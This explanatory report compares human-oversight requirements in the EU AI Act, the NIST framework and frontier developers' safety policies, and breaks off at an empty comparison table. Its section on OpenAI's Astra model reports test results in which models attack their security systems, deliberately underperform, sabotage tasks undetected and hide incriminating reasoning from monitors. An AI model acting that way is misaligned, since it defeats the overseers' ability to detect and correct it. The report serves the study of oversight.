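# Human oversight and regulation of generative AI, frontier AI and AI scientists: what the risk frameworks agree on and what the evidence shows

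## What human oversight and risk frameworks are

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people deliberately monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. Regulatory oversight means that public authorities or outside auditors acting under law supervise the companies that build and use such systems. Lawmakers, standards bodies, AI companies and researchers call for both in risk frameworks, which are documents that name the risks of a class of AI systems and set out who should do what about them. A risk framework may be a statute, a technical standard, a company policy or an academic paper. Evidence that people want oversight does not show that the oversight they prescribe reduces harm.

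### The systems and the frameworks

Four labels for AI systems recur in these documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines generative AI as AI that creates new content such as text, images or audio by learning patterns from existing data. A large language model is a model trained on large amounts of text so that it can write, translate or summarise. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model loses the label when better ones appear. An AI scientist is a system that carries out much or all of a research project, from hypothesis to experiment or paper.

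AI scientists are a type of AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a series of actions with tools such as a web browser, a command line or laboratory equipment. Bengio and colleagues list The AI Scientist-v2 as an agent, alongside the programming tool Claude Code.

The four classes overlap because each is defined by a different property. "Generative" describes a system's output, "language model" its training data and tasks, "frontier" its rank among rivals, and "AI scientist" its job. An image generator is generative AI but not a language model, and a small language model on a phone is far from the frontier. An AI scientist that runs on a leading language model belongs to all four classes, and its developer may face a separate document for each.

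A model also differs from a system. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The difference matters for oversight because filters and stop buttons are usually part of the system, so anyone who takes only the model does not get them.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, highlights that agents, unlike earlier generative AI, can act directly on the systems they connect to. A mistaken action, such as a payment that has already been sent, is harder to undo than a bad paragraph, which a reader can discard.

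Most risk frameworks define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and tie measures to levels of risk. In *AI and Human Oversight*, for example, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) sort uses of AI by their effect on well-being, safety and legal duties, assess the risk of each use, and assign a form of human involvement to match. In their examples from clinical trials, a researcher reviews the patients an AI system has selected as participants. Reports of non-serious side effects carry less risk, so software processes most of them by itself and people handle the cases it flags.

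Human oversight is usually one safeguard among several. Casper and Mindermann set out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, and human oversight comes last, after principles such as least privilege (an agent gets only the access it needs), auditability and interruptibility. Oversight depends on some of the other nine, because an overseer has little to monitor without a log and cannot step in without a way to interrupt the agent.

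### Monitoring and intervening

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a preprint by twenty researchers from fields including computer science, psychology and law, defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Because the activity must be deliberate, an organisation has to name its overseers, train them and give them a place in its procedures. A doctor who happens to notice a wrong result does something useful, but the hospital cannot count that as oversight.

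One worked example is a hospital tool that reads CT scans of the head for acute bleeding. The tool marks suspect regions, gives a probability of haemorrhage and moves urgent scans up the queue. The radiologist keeps authority over the diagnosis. The risks are a missed bleed, a late diagnosis or unnecessary treatment.

In this account, monitoring means picking up signs of trouble until there are enough to justify acting. A sign has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. For example, calcifications are a known source of error for such tools, so a high probability score next to a calcified spot should make a radiologist suspicious. But the radiologist may miss this sign because of repeated interruptions, or notice it and explain it away because they trust the score.

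Monitoring also differs from redoing the whole job, though people drift into doing that. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), domain experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for two exercises of 41 student answers each. Participants often went through the answers one by one, which left less than 15 seconds for each, and they found this ineffective and frustrating.

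Intervention is the action taken when monitoring reveals a risk. The radiologist can override the tool on one scan, ask for a second opinion or raise the alarm with the clinical lead, if she has the authority and the time. An assessment (could this error hurt the patient?) and a decision come between monitoring and intervention, and monitoring starts again after an intervention.

Gaube and colleagues find this cycle at three layers at least. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects the report on one patient before harm occurs. In the systemic layer, senior radiologists and safety staff look at many cases together, weekly or monthly, for patterns that no single scan can reveal: a cluster of overrides after a software update, say, or more frequent errors in one group of patients. They can narrow the tool's use, order its retraining or suspend it. In the compliance layer, compliance officers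 and regulators compare the tool's use with the law, the contract and the purpose for which it has approval, and they may withdraw that approval. (The preprint describes compliance oversight as monitoring in real time, but in its own radiology case this layer runs on periodic audits and incident notices, which seems the more realistic picture.)

The layers depend on one another. A radiologist's override on one scan protects that patient, but it protects later patients only if the radiologist reports it and someone in the systemic layer reads the report.

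### In the loop, on the loop, in command

A language-model agent that answers a retailer's customers and issues refunds illustrates the three arrangements that frameworks most often name. It is a better example than the hospital tool, because a doctor signs every hospital report anyway.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve an AI output or action before it takes effect. For example, a retailer's AI agent reads a complaint, checks the order and proposes an £80 refund, which is paid only if a clerk approves it. With a human on the loop, the agent issues refunds itself while a clerk watches and can step in, for instance during a ten-minute delay before each payment. With a human in command, the retailer's managers decide whether an agent should handle refunds, for which goods and up to what sum, and they can take it out of service.

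Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop by what happens when the person does nothing. They call a requirement for approval a gate and a window for a veto a switch. A clerk may see the same screen in both cases, but if the clerk goes to lunch, the customer has to wait under a gate and gets the money under a switch, rightly or wrongly.

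Oversight on the loop also varies in timing. Baum and Laux call it synchronous when the clerk can stop an individual refund, and asynchronous when a supervisor reads last week's log and adjusts the agent for next week. In the anticipatory form, managers set limits beforehand, such as a cap of £100, and revise them as they see how the agent behaves. A person judges the individual refund only in the synchronous form. One agent can combine several arrangements. For example, a person might approve refunds above £100 while a clerk watches those below and managers remain in command of the whole.

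The three names appear together in the 2019 ethics guidelines of the European Union's expert group on AI, published by the European Commission. The group describes human intervention in every decision cycle as in many cases "neither possible nor desirable", according to the text reproduced on the web page *Human Agency and Oversight*. At the refund desk, for example, reviewing 6,000 requests a day at one minute each would take 100 hours of clerks' time. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons' summary of the group's view, being in command can include deciding not to use an AI system in a particular situation.

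Sources use these terms inconsistently, however, so two frameworks that use the same phrase may require different things. The expert group counted human intervention during a system's design as "on the loop", which is very different from a clerk watching payments. Kandikatla and Radeljić's example of a human in command is a researcher who approves, changes or rejects an AI system's safety predictions in a clinical trial, but that person is in the loop by the definitions above. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) reserves "in command" for people who determine the high-level functioning of the AI, and adds "out of the loop" for systems that operate with no human input.

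Baum and Laux, who are also among the twenty contributors to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, go further and argue that approval alone is not oversight. They count a clerk who clicks "approve" on every refund without looking as part of the process, because an overseer must have the preparation and the means to watch the process and stop it. A well-prepared person on the loop, who monitors the process and can intervene, may therefore give better protection than a person in the loop who approves each step perfunctorily. They read Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires effective oversight of high-risk systems, in the same way. They accept that one person can hold both roles, but warn that someone whose approval the work depends on has less distance from it.

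This disagreement is partly about definitions, since nearly everyone would count a radiologist who both uses the tool and checks it as an overseer. Still, it shows that requiring human approval ensures only that someone clicks "approve", not that they exercise judgement, a distinction that the phrase "human in the loop" tends to hide.

### Who does the overseeing

The clerk works for the retailer, which only uses the agent. She sees the conversation and can stop a payment, but she cannot change the model. The developer's staff can change it and may see patterns across thousands of customers, though their employer earns money from the product. An outside auditor is more independent but sees only what a contract or law allows, and can usually report a fault but not order a repair. A public authority can give orders but tends to know the least because, as Bengio and colleagues note, the public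 and policymakers have limited knowledge of how companies develop, safeguard and test most advanced models, especially those used only internally.

For agents, the list is even longer. Casper and Mindermann describe responsibility as spread over developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and conclude that none of them can make agents reliable and secure alone. They also note that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations. Internal oversight at these companies may therefore involve few humans, and the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify it.

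A call for "more oversight" can mean more of any of these, and some people want one kind in place of another. Ben Green, whom Kandikatla and Radeljić cite, argued in 2022 that people cannot perform the oversight that policies assign to them, and proposed shifting from human to institutional oversight. Someone who agrees with Green wants stricter supervision but has less confidence in the individual who monitors the system.

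### What "effective" means

Gaube and colleagues consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe than it would have been without the overseer. Having every oversight shift staffed therefore doesn't show that oversight is effective. They distinguish three increasingly demanding ways of meeting this standard.

Handover is the least demanding. The person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. For example, if a scan never reaches the AI server, or the image is blurred because the patient moved, the radiologist reads it unaided. Error detection is more demanding because the tool appears to be working. If it reports no bleed when there is one, the radiologist has to find the bleed and overrule the tool. Synergy is the most demanding. The overseer has to correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones unchanged, well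 enough that person and system together do better than either would alone.

A person can detect a tool's errors without achieving synergy with it. In an invented example, a tool alone finds 90 of 100 bleeds and a radiologist alone finds 85. When she works with the tool, she catches four of the ten bleeds it missed but dismisses six of its correct alarms, so together they find 88. She does better with the tool than without it, but the patients as a group would have been slightly safer with the tool alone. A hospital that counted only her successful corrections would record a success and miss the six bleeds she dismissed.

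The right standard depends on the purpose. A hospital that wants someone to read scans when the server is down needs handover. A hospital that justifies the radiologist's review by its benefit to patients needs to know at least whether the radiologist and the tool together perform better than the tool alone.

### Kinds of evidence

Laws, standards and company policies are good evidence of what their writers prescribe or promise, but very poor evidence of what happens in practice, for example in a radiology department. Surveys and public statements show who wants oversight and how strongly, though respondents who choose "more oversight" may have a clerk, an auditor or a ministry in mind. Arguments can give reasons to expect oversight to work or fail and can reveal conflicts between demands, but they cannot establish an error rate.

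Experiments can measure how many of an AI system's mistakes reviewers miss, because a researcher who plants mistakes in the output knows how many there are. They are somewhat artificial, since participants know that they are in a study and no real patient depends on them. Observing people at their ordinary work with AI agents avoids this problem and shows how often they approve actions, interrupt the agent or stop watching, but usually nobody knows how many of the approved actions were wrong.

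Incident reports describe a single failure in detail, sometimes down to the minute when a person could have stopped it. They cannot show how often oversight succeeds, because errors that an overseer catches in time seldom lead to a report. The record of laws in force shows whether companies submit the required filings and whether authorities act on them. It is much harder to establish whether a law has reduced harm, especially when the law is new.

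## What frameworks for generative AI and language models require

The European Union's legally binding AI Act and the voluntary risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) both call for human oversight. They differ on who oversees a system, what that person oversees and when, what power they have to stop it, how an organisation makes sure they are competent, and who checks from outside. On several of these points, the NIST framework goes further than the Act.

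### Article 14: what the provider must build

The AI Act bases its oversight duties on what a system is for, regardless of its technology. The duties cover a language model when a company builds it into a high-risk system, which in most cases means a system for a listed use such as hiring, credit scoring or biometric identification. They fall on the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the duties for listed uses have been postponed and will apply from 2 December 2027.

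Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, according to the amended text of July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in particular those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. It therefore does not replace those requirements, and a provider whose CT tool misses too many bleeds cannot excuse the tool's poor accuracy on the grounds that a radiologist oversees it.

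The provider can pursue this aim by building controls into the system, by telling the deployer which measures to carry out, or by doing both. For the CT tool, a built-in control might be a button that stops the tool from reordering the scan queue. A measure for the hospital might be a second reading whenever the tool marks a calcified spot. Because either kind can suffice, a provider may be tempted to write instructions where it could have changed the design. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, but the provider judges whether they do before the system goes on sale.

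The article mainly lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand its capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system in a particular situation. They also need a stop button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state.

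Some of these abilities are much easier to check than others. An inspector can press the stop button and see whether the system reaches a safe state, which recruitment software would not do if it halted after sending half of the rejection letters. Awareness of automation bias is harder to check. The clause only requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias, so a provider could arguably satisfy it with a warning on the screen and a page in the manual. The article contains no test of whether overseers catch more of the system's errors as a result.

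None of these clauses requires anyone to approve an output before it takes effect, so Article 14 is not a general requirement for a human in the loop. The provider and deployer may choose between approval and veto, which Baum and Laux call a gate and a switch.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that recognises faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. But this rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, even though a false match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty.

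The two people also need not be very independent of each other. Under recital 73 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they may come from the same organisation, and one may be the person who operates the system. The less independent they are, the less the second person adds. Suppose each verifier wrongly accepts one false match in five. If they judge independently, both accept one in 25. If the second always goes along with the first, the pair still accepts one in five, with twice the staff costs of a single verifier.

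### Article 26: what the deployer must do

Article 26 places further duties on the deployer, because a stop button is of little use to someone who doesn't know when to press it or isn't allowed to. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must use the system according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The updated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms that the July 2026 amendments did not change this wording.

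The same amendments did relax a broader duty on AI literacy for staff in general. Organisations must still promote adequate knowledge of AI, but according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* they no longer have to ensure a specific level of it. The requirement for overseers is now stricter than this duty, but it is also vague. Article 26 does not specify hours of training, an examination or a maximum caseload, and it lets deployers decide how to organise their own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. A recruiter with one day of training and 500 applications to check in a morning might have competence, training and authority on paper, leaving only the question of whether she had enough "support" open to dispute.

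Companies may also underestimate what the clause requires. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a body for privacy and AI compliance workers, describes firms that treat an organisational chart as sufficient proof of oversight. A chart identifies the overseer and perhaps her superior, but it doesn't show that she is trained or could overrule the system without getting into trouble. Governance specialists in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly caution against using oversight as a catch-all for managing risk, because so much depends on the person doing it. These are practitioners' impressions rather than survey results, so they don't establish how common the problem is.

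Article 26 also requires the deployer as an organisation, not only the individual overseer, to stop using a system in some circumstances. The deployer must monitor the system's operation. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the public body that polices products on sale). After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. An authority investigating a complaint about a decision needs these logs as a record of what the system produced. Deployers must also cooperate with the authorities in any action on the system.

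An employer must also tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system on those workers at the workplace. A deployer whose listed system makes decisions about people, or helps make them, must tell those people that it is using the system on them. Such notices help catch errors only indirectly, by letting someone who suspects a mistake ask about it. That person often knows facts that the overseer does not.

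Police who use biometric identification to search recorded footage for a particular suspect need authorisation from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. They must obtain it beforehand or within 48 hours, except when they first identify a potential suspect from objective facts tied to the offence. If authorisation is refused, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. They may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the system's output. Banks and other financial institutions are treated as meeting the monitoring duty if they comply with the internal governance rules of EU financial law, so the quality of their monitoring depends on rules that legislators may not have written with language models in mind.

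### Language models outside the high-risk uses

Most chatbot conversations don't involve a listed use. The refund agent from the previous section, for instance, would probably not count as high-risk, so neither article would require the retailer to have a clerk watch it. Whether a system is high-risk depends on how a company uses it. IAPP's account of deployers contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with one that ranks job applicants, and the same language model could run both. The European Commission's draft guidelines on classification, which Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes, give companies some help with borderline cases.

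The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, on which companies build chatbots, agents and much else. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content among the duties of every provider. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) also lists a duty to give information to companies that build on the model, with an exception for free open-source models. A company that turns a language model into hiring software needs this information because it can hardly explain the software's limitations to a recruiter without knowing the model's.

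Providers of the most capable models have further duties because such models may carry "systemic risk", roughly a risk of significant harm across the EU market. *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires them to evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

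None of these duties is comparable to Article 14. Nobody has to be able to override an output, and the developer does not have to supply a stop button or appoint an overseer with particular training. Article 55 lets developers choose how to reduce systemic risks, so they might use human monitoring, and they may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. For general-purpose models, the Act has regulators oversee the developer and leaves human oversight of the model in use to whoever builds or deploys a high-risk system with it. It divides oversight this way because a model's developer cannot know whether a given answer will end up in a poem or a credit decision. As a result, an agent with access to a company's payments and email may need no human overseer under EU law if its job is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

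### NIST's framework and its Generative AI Profile

The American framework starts from each organisation's own tolerance for risk. NIST, a federal agency that develops measurements and standards, released it in January 2023. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the agency is now revising it, and in April 2026 published a concept note for a version aimed at critical infrastructure. The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Each contains more specific outcomes for an organisation to work towards, and NIST states in its *AI RMF Core* (2023) that these are not a checklist.

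One of these outcomes, MAP 3.5, deals directly with human oversight. myctrl.tools' *MAP-3.5* gives its wording as "processes for human oversight are defined, assessed, and documented" in line with the organisation's policies. The organisation therefore writes the standard against which it assesses itself. A bank whose policy requires an officer to read every refusal could meet this outcome, and so could a start-up whose policy is to look through complaints once a month.

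In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), which applies its AI risk management framework to generative AI. The profile covers twelve risks, including confident but false output and easier access to information about weapons. Another is "human-AI configuration", meaning arrangements or interactions between a person and a system that lead the person to rely on it too much, avoid it without good reason, treat it as human or become emotionally entangled with it.

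This risk is broader than the automation bias of Article 14 because it includes unjustified aversion. In the previous section's invented example, the radiologist dismissed more correct alarms than she found bleeds the tool had missed. A hospital that trained her only to distrust the tool could lead her to dismiss even more correct alarms. Article 14 requires that overseers can interpret output correctly, which would cover both mistakes if read broadly, but it names only over-reliance.

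Yet the Profile offers little guidance on how to oversee. It suggests actions under many of the framework's outcomes, but none under MAP 3.5, the outcome on human oversight. NIST's general explanation for such gaps is that the public working group that informed the document focused on governance, testing before release, incident disclosure and content provenance (where a piece of text or an image came from and who has altered it). NIST left room to add other outcomes later.

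That focus also affects the Profile's actions on competence. Those under MAP 3.4 include checking whether operators understand the origin of content and adding lessons on digital transparency to existing training. These help someone spot a fake photograph more than they help a recruiter judge a ranking. Other suggestions are more useful for oversight. NIST proposes certification programmes that test people's proficiency in managing the risks of generative AI, keeping tests of the person separate from tests of the system, and tracking how combinations of people and AI systems perform over time. The last of these comes close to Gaube and colleagues' standard of effectiveness, because an organisation that followed it properly would learn whether its reviewers improve the result.

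The Profile treats stopping a system mainly as a task for management. It recommends that an organisation have a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses unacceptable risk. The organisation should also write down criteria for deactivating a system, review them regularly and give staff a way to escalate incidents to the people responsible for risk. Halting development goes beyond Article 14, which concerns systems in use. However, the criteria depend on the organisation's own risk tolerance, and staff who see something go wrong get a way to report it to their superiors, whereas Article 14 would give them a stop button.

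NIST also recommends independent evaluation in proportion to the risk. People who run structured feedback exercises, such as adversarial tests, should not be directly involved in developing the same model, and the organisation should protect employees who report serious dangers. These are sensible checks on self-assessment, but no authority receives the results, and an organisation can ignore an evaluator's conclusion without breaching any duty under the framework.

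Public bodies can give such recommendations more force by building them into their own policies. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), part of the state's policy on responsible use of AI, maps its requirements to the NIST framework. Checking a sample may be enough for repetitive tasks such as reading text from scanned documents, while uses that the state flags as higher-risk need more detailed review requirements. Before releasing AI-assisted work, a reviewer should be able to say honestly that "if this is wrong, it's on me". This declaration makes clear who is responsible for errors, but it gives less assurance that the reviewer is competent, because she can sincerely accept responsibility for an error that she has no means of detecting.

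NIST has also mapped its framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. In this mapping, the periodic review of risk management corresponds to clauses on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment. Keeping an inventory of AI systems corresponds to documenting resources, including data, computing and staff. These parts of both texts cover the organisation's procedures, and an organisation can follow them fully while giving the person at the screen only four seconds for each decision.

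### The six questions side by side

The table shows the main differences. It lists the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models separately because they differ on most of the questions.

| Question | AI Act: high-risk systems | AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk | NIST framework and Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees? | People whom the deployer assigns; two for remote biometric identification, with exceptions | No individual overseer; the developer manages the risks | Whoever the organisation's policy names |
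| What do they oversee? | One system and its outputs | The model and its risks across the EU | All the organisation's generative AI systems |
| When? | While the system is in use | During development, at release and in use | From design to retirement |
| What power to stop? | The overseer can override outputs and halt the system; the deployer must suspend risky use | No specific power; the developer must reduce systemic risks | Management halts or deactivates the system by its own criteria |
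| How is competence secured? | Competence, training, authority and support, with no set level | No rule for overseers | Suggested training, certification and proficiency tests |
| Who checks from outside? | Market surveillance authorities | The AI Office | Independent evaluators, if the organisation engages them |
| Does it bind? | Yes, for listed uses from 2 December 2027 | Yes, since 2 August 2025 | No |

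Only the high-risk column lists powers for an individual overseer, and only the NIST column suggests measuring how well that person performs. An organisation that wanted effective oversight would need both, because reviewers need the power to stop a bad decision when it happens and have little chance to improve unless they learn which of their own decisions were wrong.

### One hiring system under both texts

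Suppose a retailer receives 2,000 applications for 20 jobs. It buys language-model software that ranks the applications and passes the top 100 to a recruiter. The recruiter reads those 100 and invites some of the applicants to interviews. The retailer would say under either framework that a human oversees the system.

The AI Act lists employment screening as a high-risk use, according to a summary by the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, so the retailer has little say in how serious the use is. Once the duties apply, the software company must supply the means to understand, override and stop the ranking, and the retailer must assign a suitable recruiter to oversee it. Under the NIST framework, the retailer decides the risk level itself. The Profile suggests that it consider harm to fundamental rights and whether some groups are affected more than others. A careful retailer would probably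 also conclude that hiring is high-risk, but a less careful one could conclude that the software only sorts documents.

Article 26 of the Act requires the retailer to tell applicants about the system, whereas the Profile only recommends that it consider disclosing its use of generative AI. The Act also requires the retailer to keep the system's logs for at least six months. The Profile recommends a retention policy for the history of tests but sets no minimum period, so if a rejected applicant complained after three months, the record of the ranking might be gone. If the retailer found signs that the software was discriminating against older applicants, the Act would probably oblige it to suspend the software and notify the authority, while under the framework it would consult criteria it had written itself.

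In other respects, a retailer that followed NIST's voluntary text would do more than the EU's Articles 14 and 26 require. NIST suggests continuously monitoring whether outputs are equitable across groups and getting feedback from the communities affected. The two EU articles do not tell the recruiter to compare groups; the Act deals with bias mainly in its rules on data. NIST also suggests tracking the results of people and systems together. To do that, the retailer would need to check how often the recruiter changes the ranking and whether her changes improve it, which neither EU article specifically requires.

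Neither text requires the recruiter to look at the 1,900 applications the software did not put forward. Article 14 gives her the power to override a rejection, but she can't use it on an application she never sees. This is a large gap in what counts as oversight under both frameworks, because a wrongly rejected applicant is the most obvious victim of such a system. EU data protection law separately restricts some decisions that software makes entirely by itself.

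The retailer could close part of the gap by sampling. Suppose 19 of the 1,900 rejections, or 1%, were mistakes, and the recruiter reads 95 of the rejected applications at random. Her sample would contain about one of the 19 on average, with a 38% chance of containing none. Even if she recognised every mistake she saw, she would usually find one or none. If a fifth of the rejected applicants were suitable for the job, a sample of this size could reveal the problem, because it would contain about 19 of them. But it is a poor way to find rare errors, and neither framework sets a sample size or an error rate from which the retailer could work out whether it must find rare errors or only detect widespread ones.

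### Agents that act faster than people

The recruiter in the hiring example has time to review a ranking, because a delay of a few days does no serious harm. An AI agent may carry out many actions before anyone has read the first alert. If it takes one action a second and the overseer needs half a minute to understand the alert and press stop, the agent will take another 30 actions before it stops.

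Participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The workshop drew more than 400 people from government, companies, universities and civil society. The warning reflects practitioners' judgment rather than measured response times. In response, NIST made updating its incident guidance a priority. It plans guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents, and separate voluntary principles for cases in which highly capable agents act outside their intended task during training and testing. A new task group will work on monitoring and containing such agents.

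The AI Act already leaves some room to address this problem, because Article 14 requires oversight measures that match a system's level of autonomy. A provider of a fast agent for a high-risk use could hardly claim that a stop button alone is enough. The agent would also need limits that take effect without waiting for a person, such as a payment cap or a list of actions that always require approval. People would set those limits before the agent starts, so their oversight would depend on how well they had anticipated what it might do.

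## What frontier AI frameworks promise

Developers of frontier AI also set limits before a system is in use, mostly under rules they write themselves. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. The people who apply the framework oversee a development programme, whereas a recruiter or radiologist who uses AI oversees its outputs. They decide whether training may continue, whether colleagues may use a new model at work and whether customers may have it. They make few of these decisions, but a single mistake can affect everyone who later uses the model or is harmed by its use.

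### From a threshold to a report

The developer first describes a capability threshold, which is an ability a model would need before it could contribute to severe harm, typically something like helping a novice make a biological weapon. Staff then run automated tests on each new model, and experts try to find the most it can do. If the model reaches the threshold, it needs safeguards such as refusals, monitoring or stronger protection against theft. Someone with authority decides whether the safeguards are good enough to go ahead, and the company publishes a report.

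OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It has two levels, High and Critical. According to The Decoder, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. The earlier deadline makes sense because a very capable model could do damage from inside the company before its release. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but OpenAI's management makes the final decision.

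### How OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two conditions for the Critical level in cybersecurity, either of which is enough. A model meets the first if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected real-world systems and build working exploits for them. It meets the second if it can devise and carry out novel kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a high-level goal. No test score corresponds exactly to "many" or "novel", so someone has to judge whether a model's results meet those terms.

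On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level. Because of this doubt, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

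Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. But the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate assessments led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

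On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, its first model at that level. In the same announcement it judged the safeguards sufficient for release. They had to cover both misuse by customers and harmful actions that the model takes without being asked.

On misuse, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for Sol. Other layers, such as automatic classifiers, would have to catch the remaining one in twelve or so. On unauthorised actions, OpenAI tested whether models given very hard or impossible tasks would attack the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also added monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it automatically.

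The designation led OpenAI to limit access. Only a small group of testers would initially get Astra's advanced cyber capabilities, followed by approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Other users would get a version with stricter safeguards. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or the programming tool Codex, the user may have to review the action before it continues. If the task comes from software that calls the model directly, it stops without that option. A decision about the whole programme can therefore also lead to human review of a single action. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI has since limited access to a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, in a similar way, releasing it in November to a small group of vetted customers.

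OpenAI's announcement does not name the person or committee that approved Astra's release, so outsiders cannot tell whether management followed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation or whether anyone dissented.

OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) on 3 September, the day of the release. It disclosed that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI stresses that these tests were adversarial and that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than Sol overall. Still, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence if the model has also become better at hiding bad behaviour. Publishing the result was useful, but the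 public learned of it only after the decision to release had been made.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compared

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It relies on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out planned improvements to safeguards, and a Risk Report, which assesses the current dangers of the company's models. The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches one, staff prepare a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body reviews the safety case before the model is released. For capabilities that could speed up AI research, the review also covers large-scale use inside the company.

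OpenAI has moved closer to this approach. In August it began to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. By November it required safety cases and a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from there to customers. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but this wording doesn't specify how often either body gets involved.

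The outside checks vary greatly in depth. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on the danger that AI might automate research and development. According to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also saw five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public text, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines anticipated in the updated review. An outside reader can thus affect how a company describes its own risks by checking its argument, even without running a new test.

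METR also carried out a broader exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how it uses and monitors AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which unpublished details could appear in the public report.

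| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
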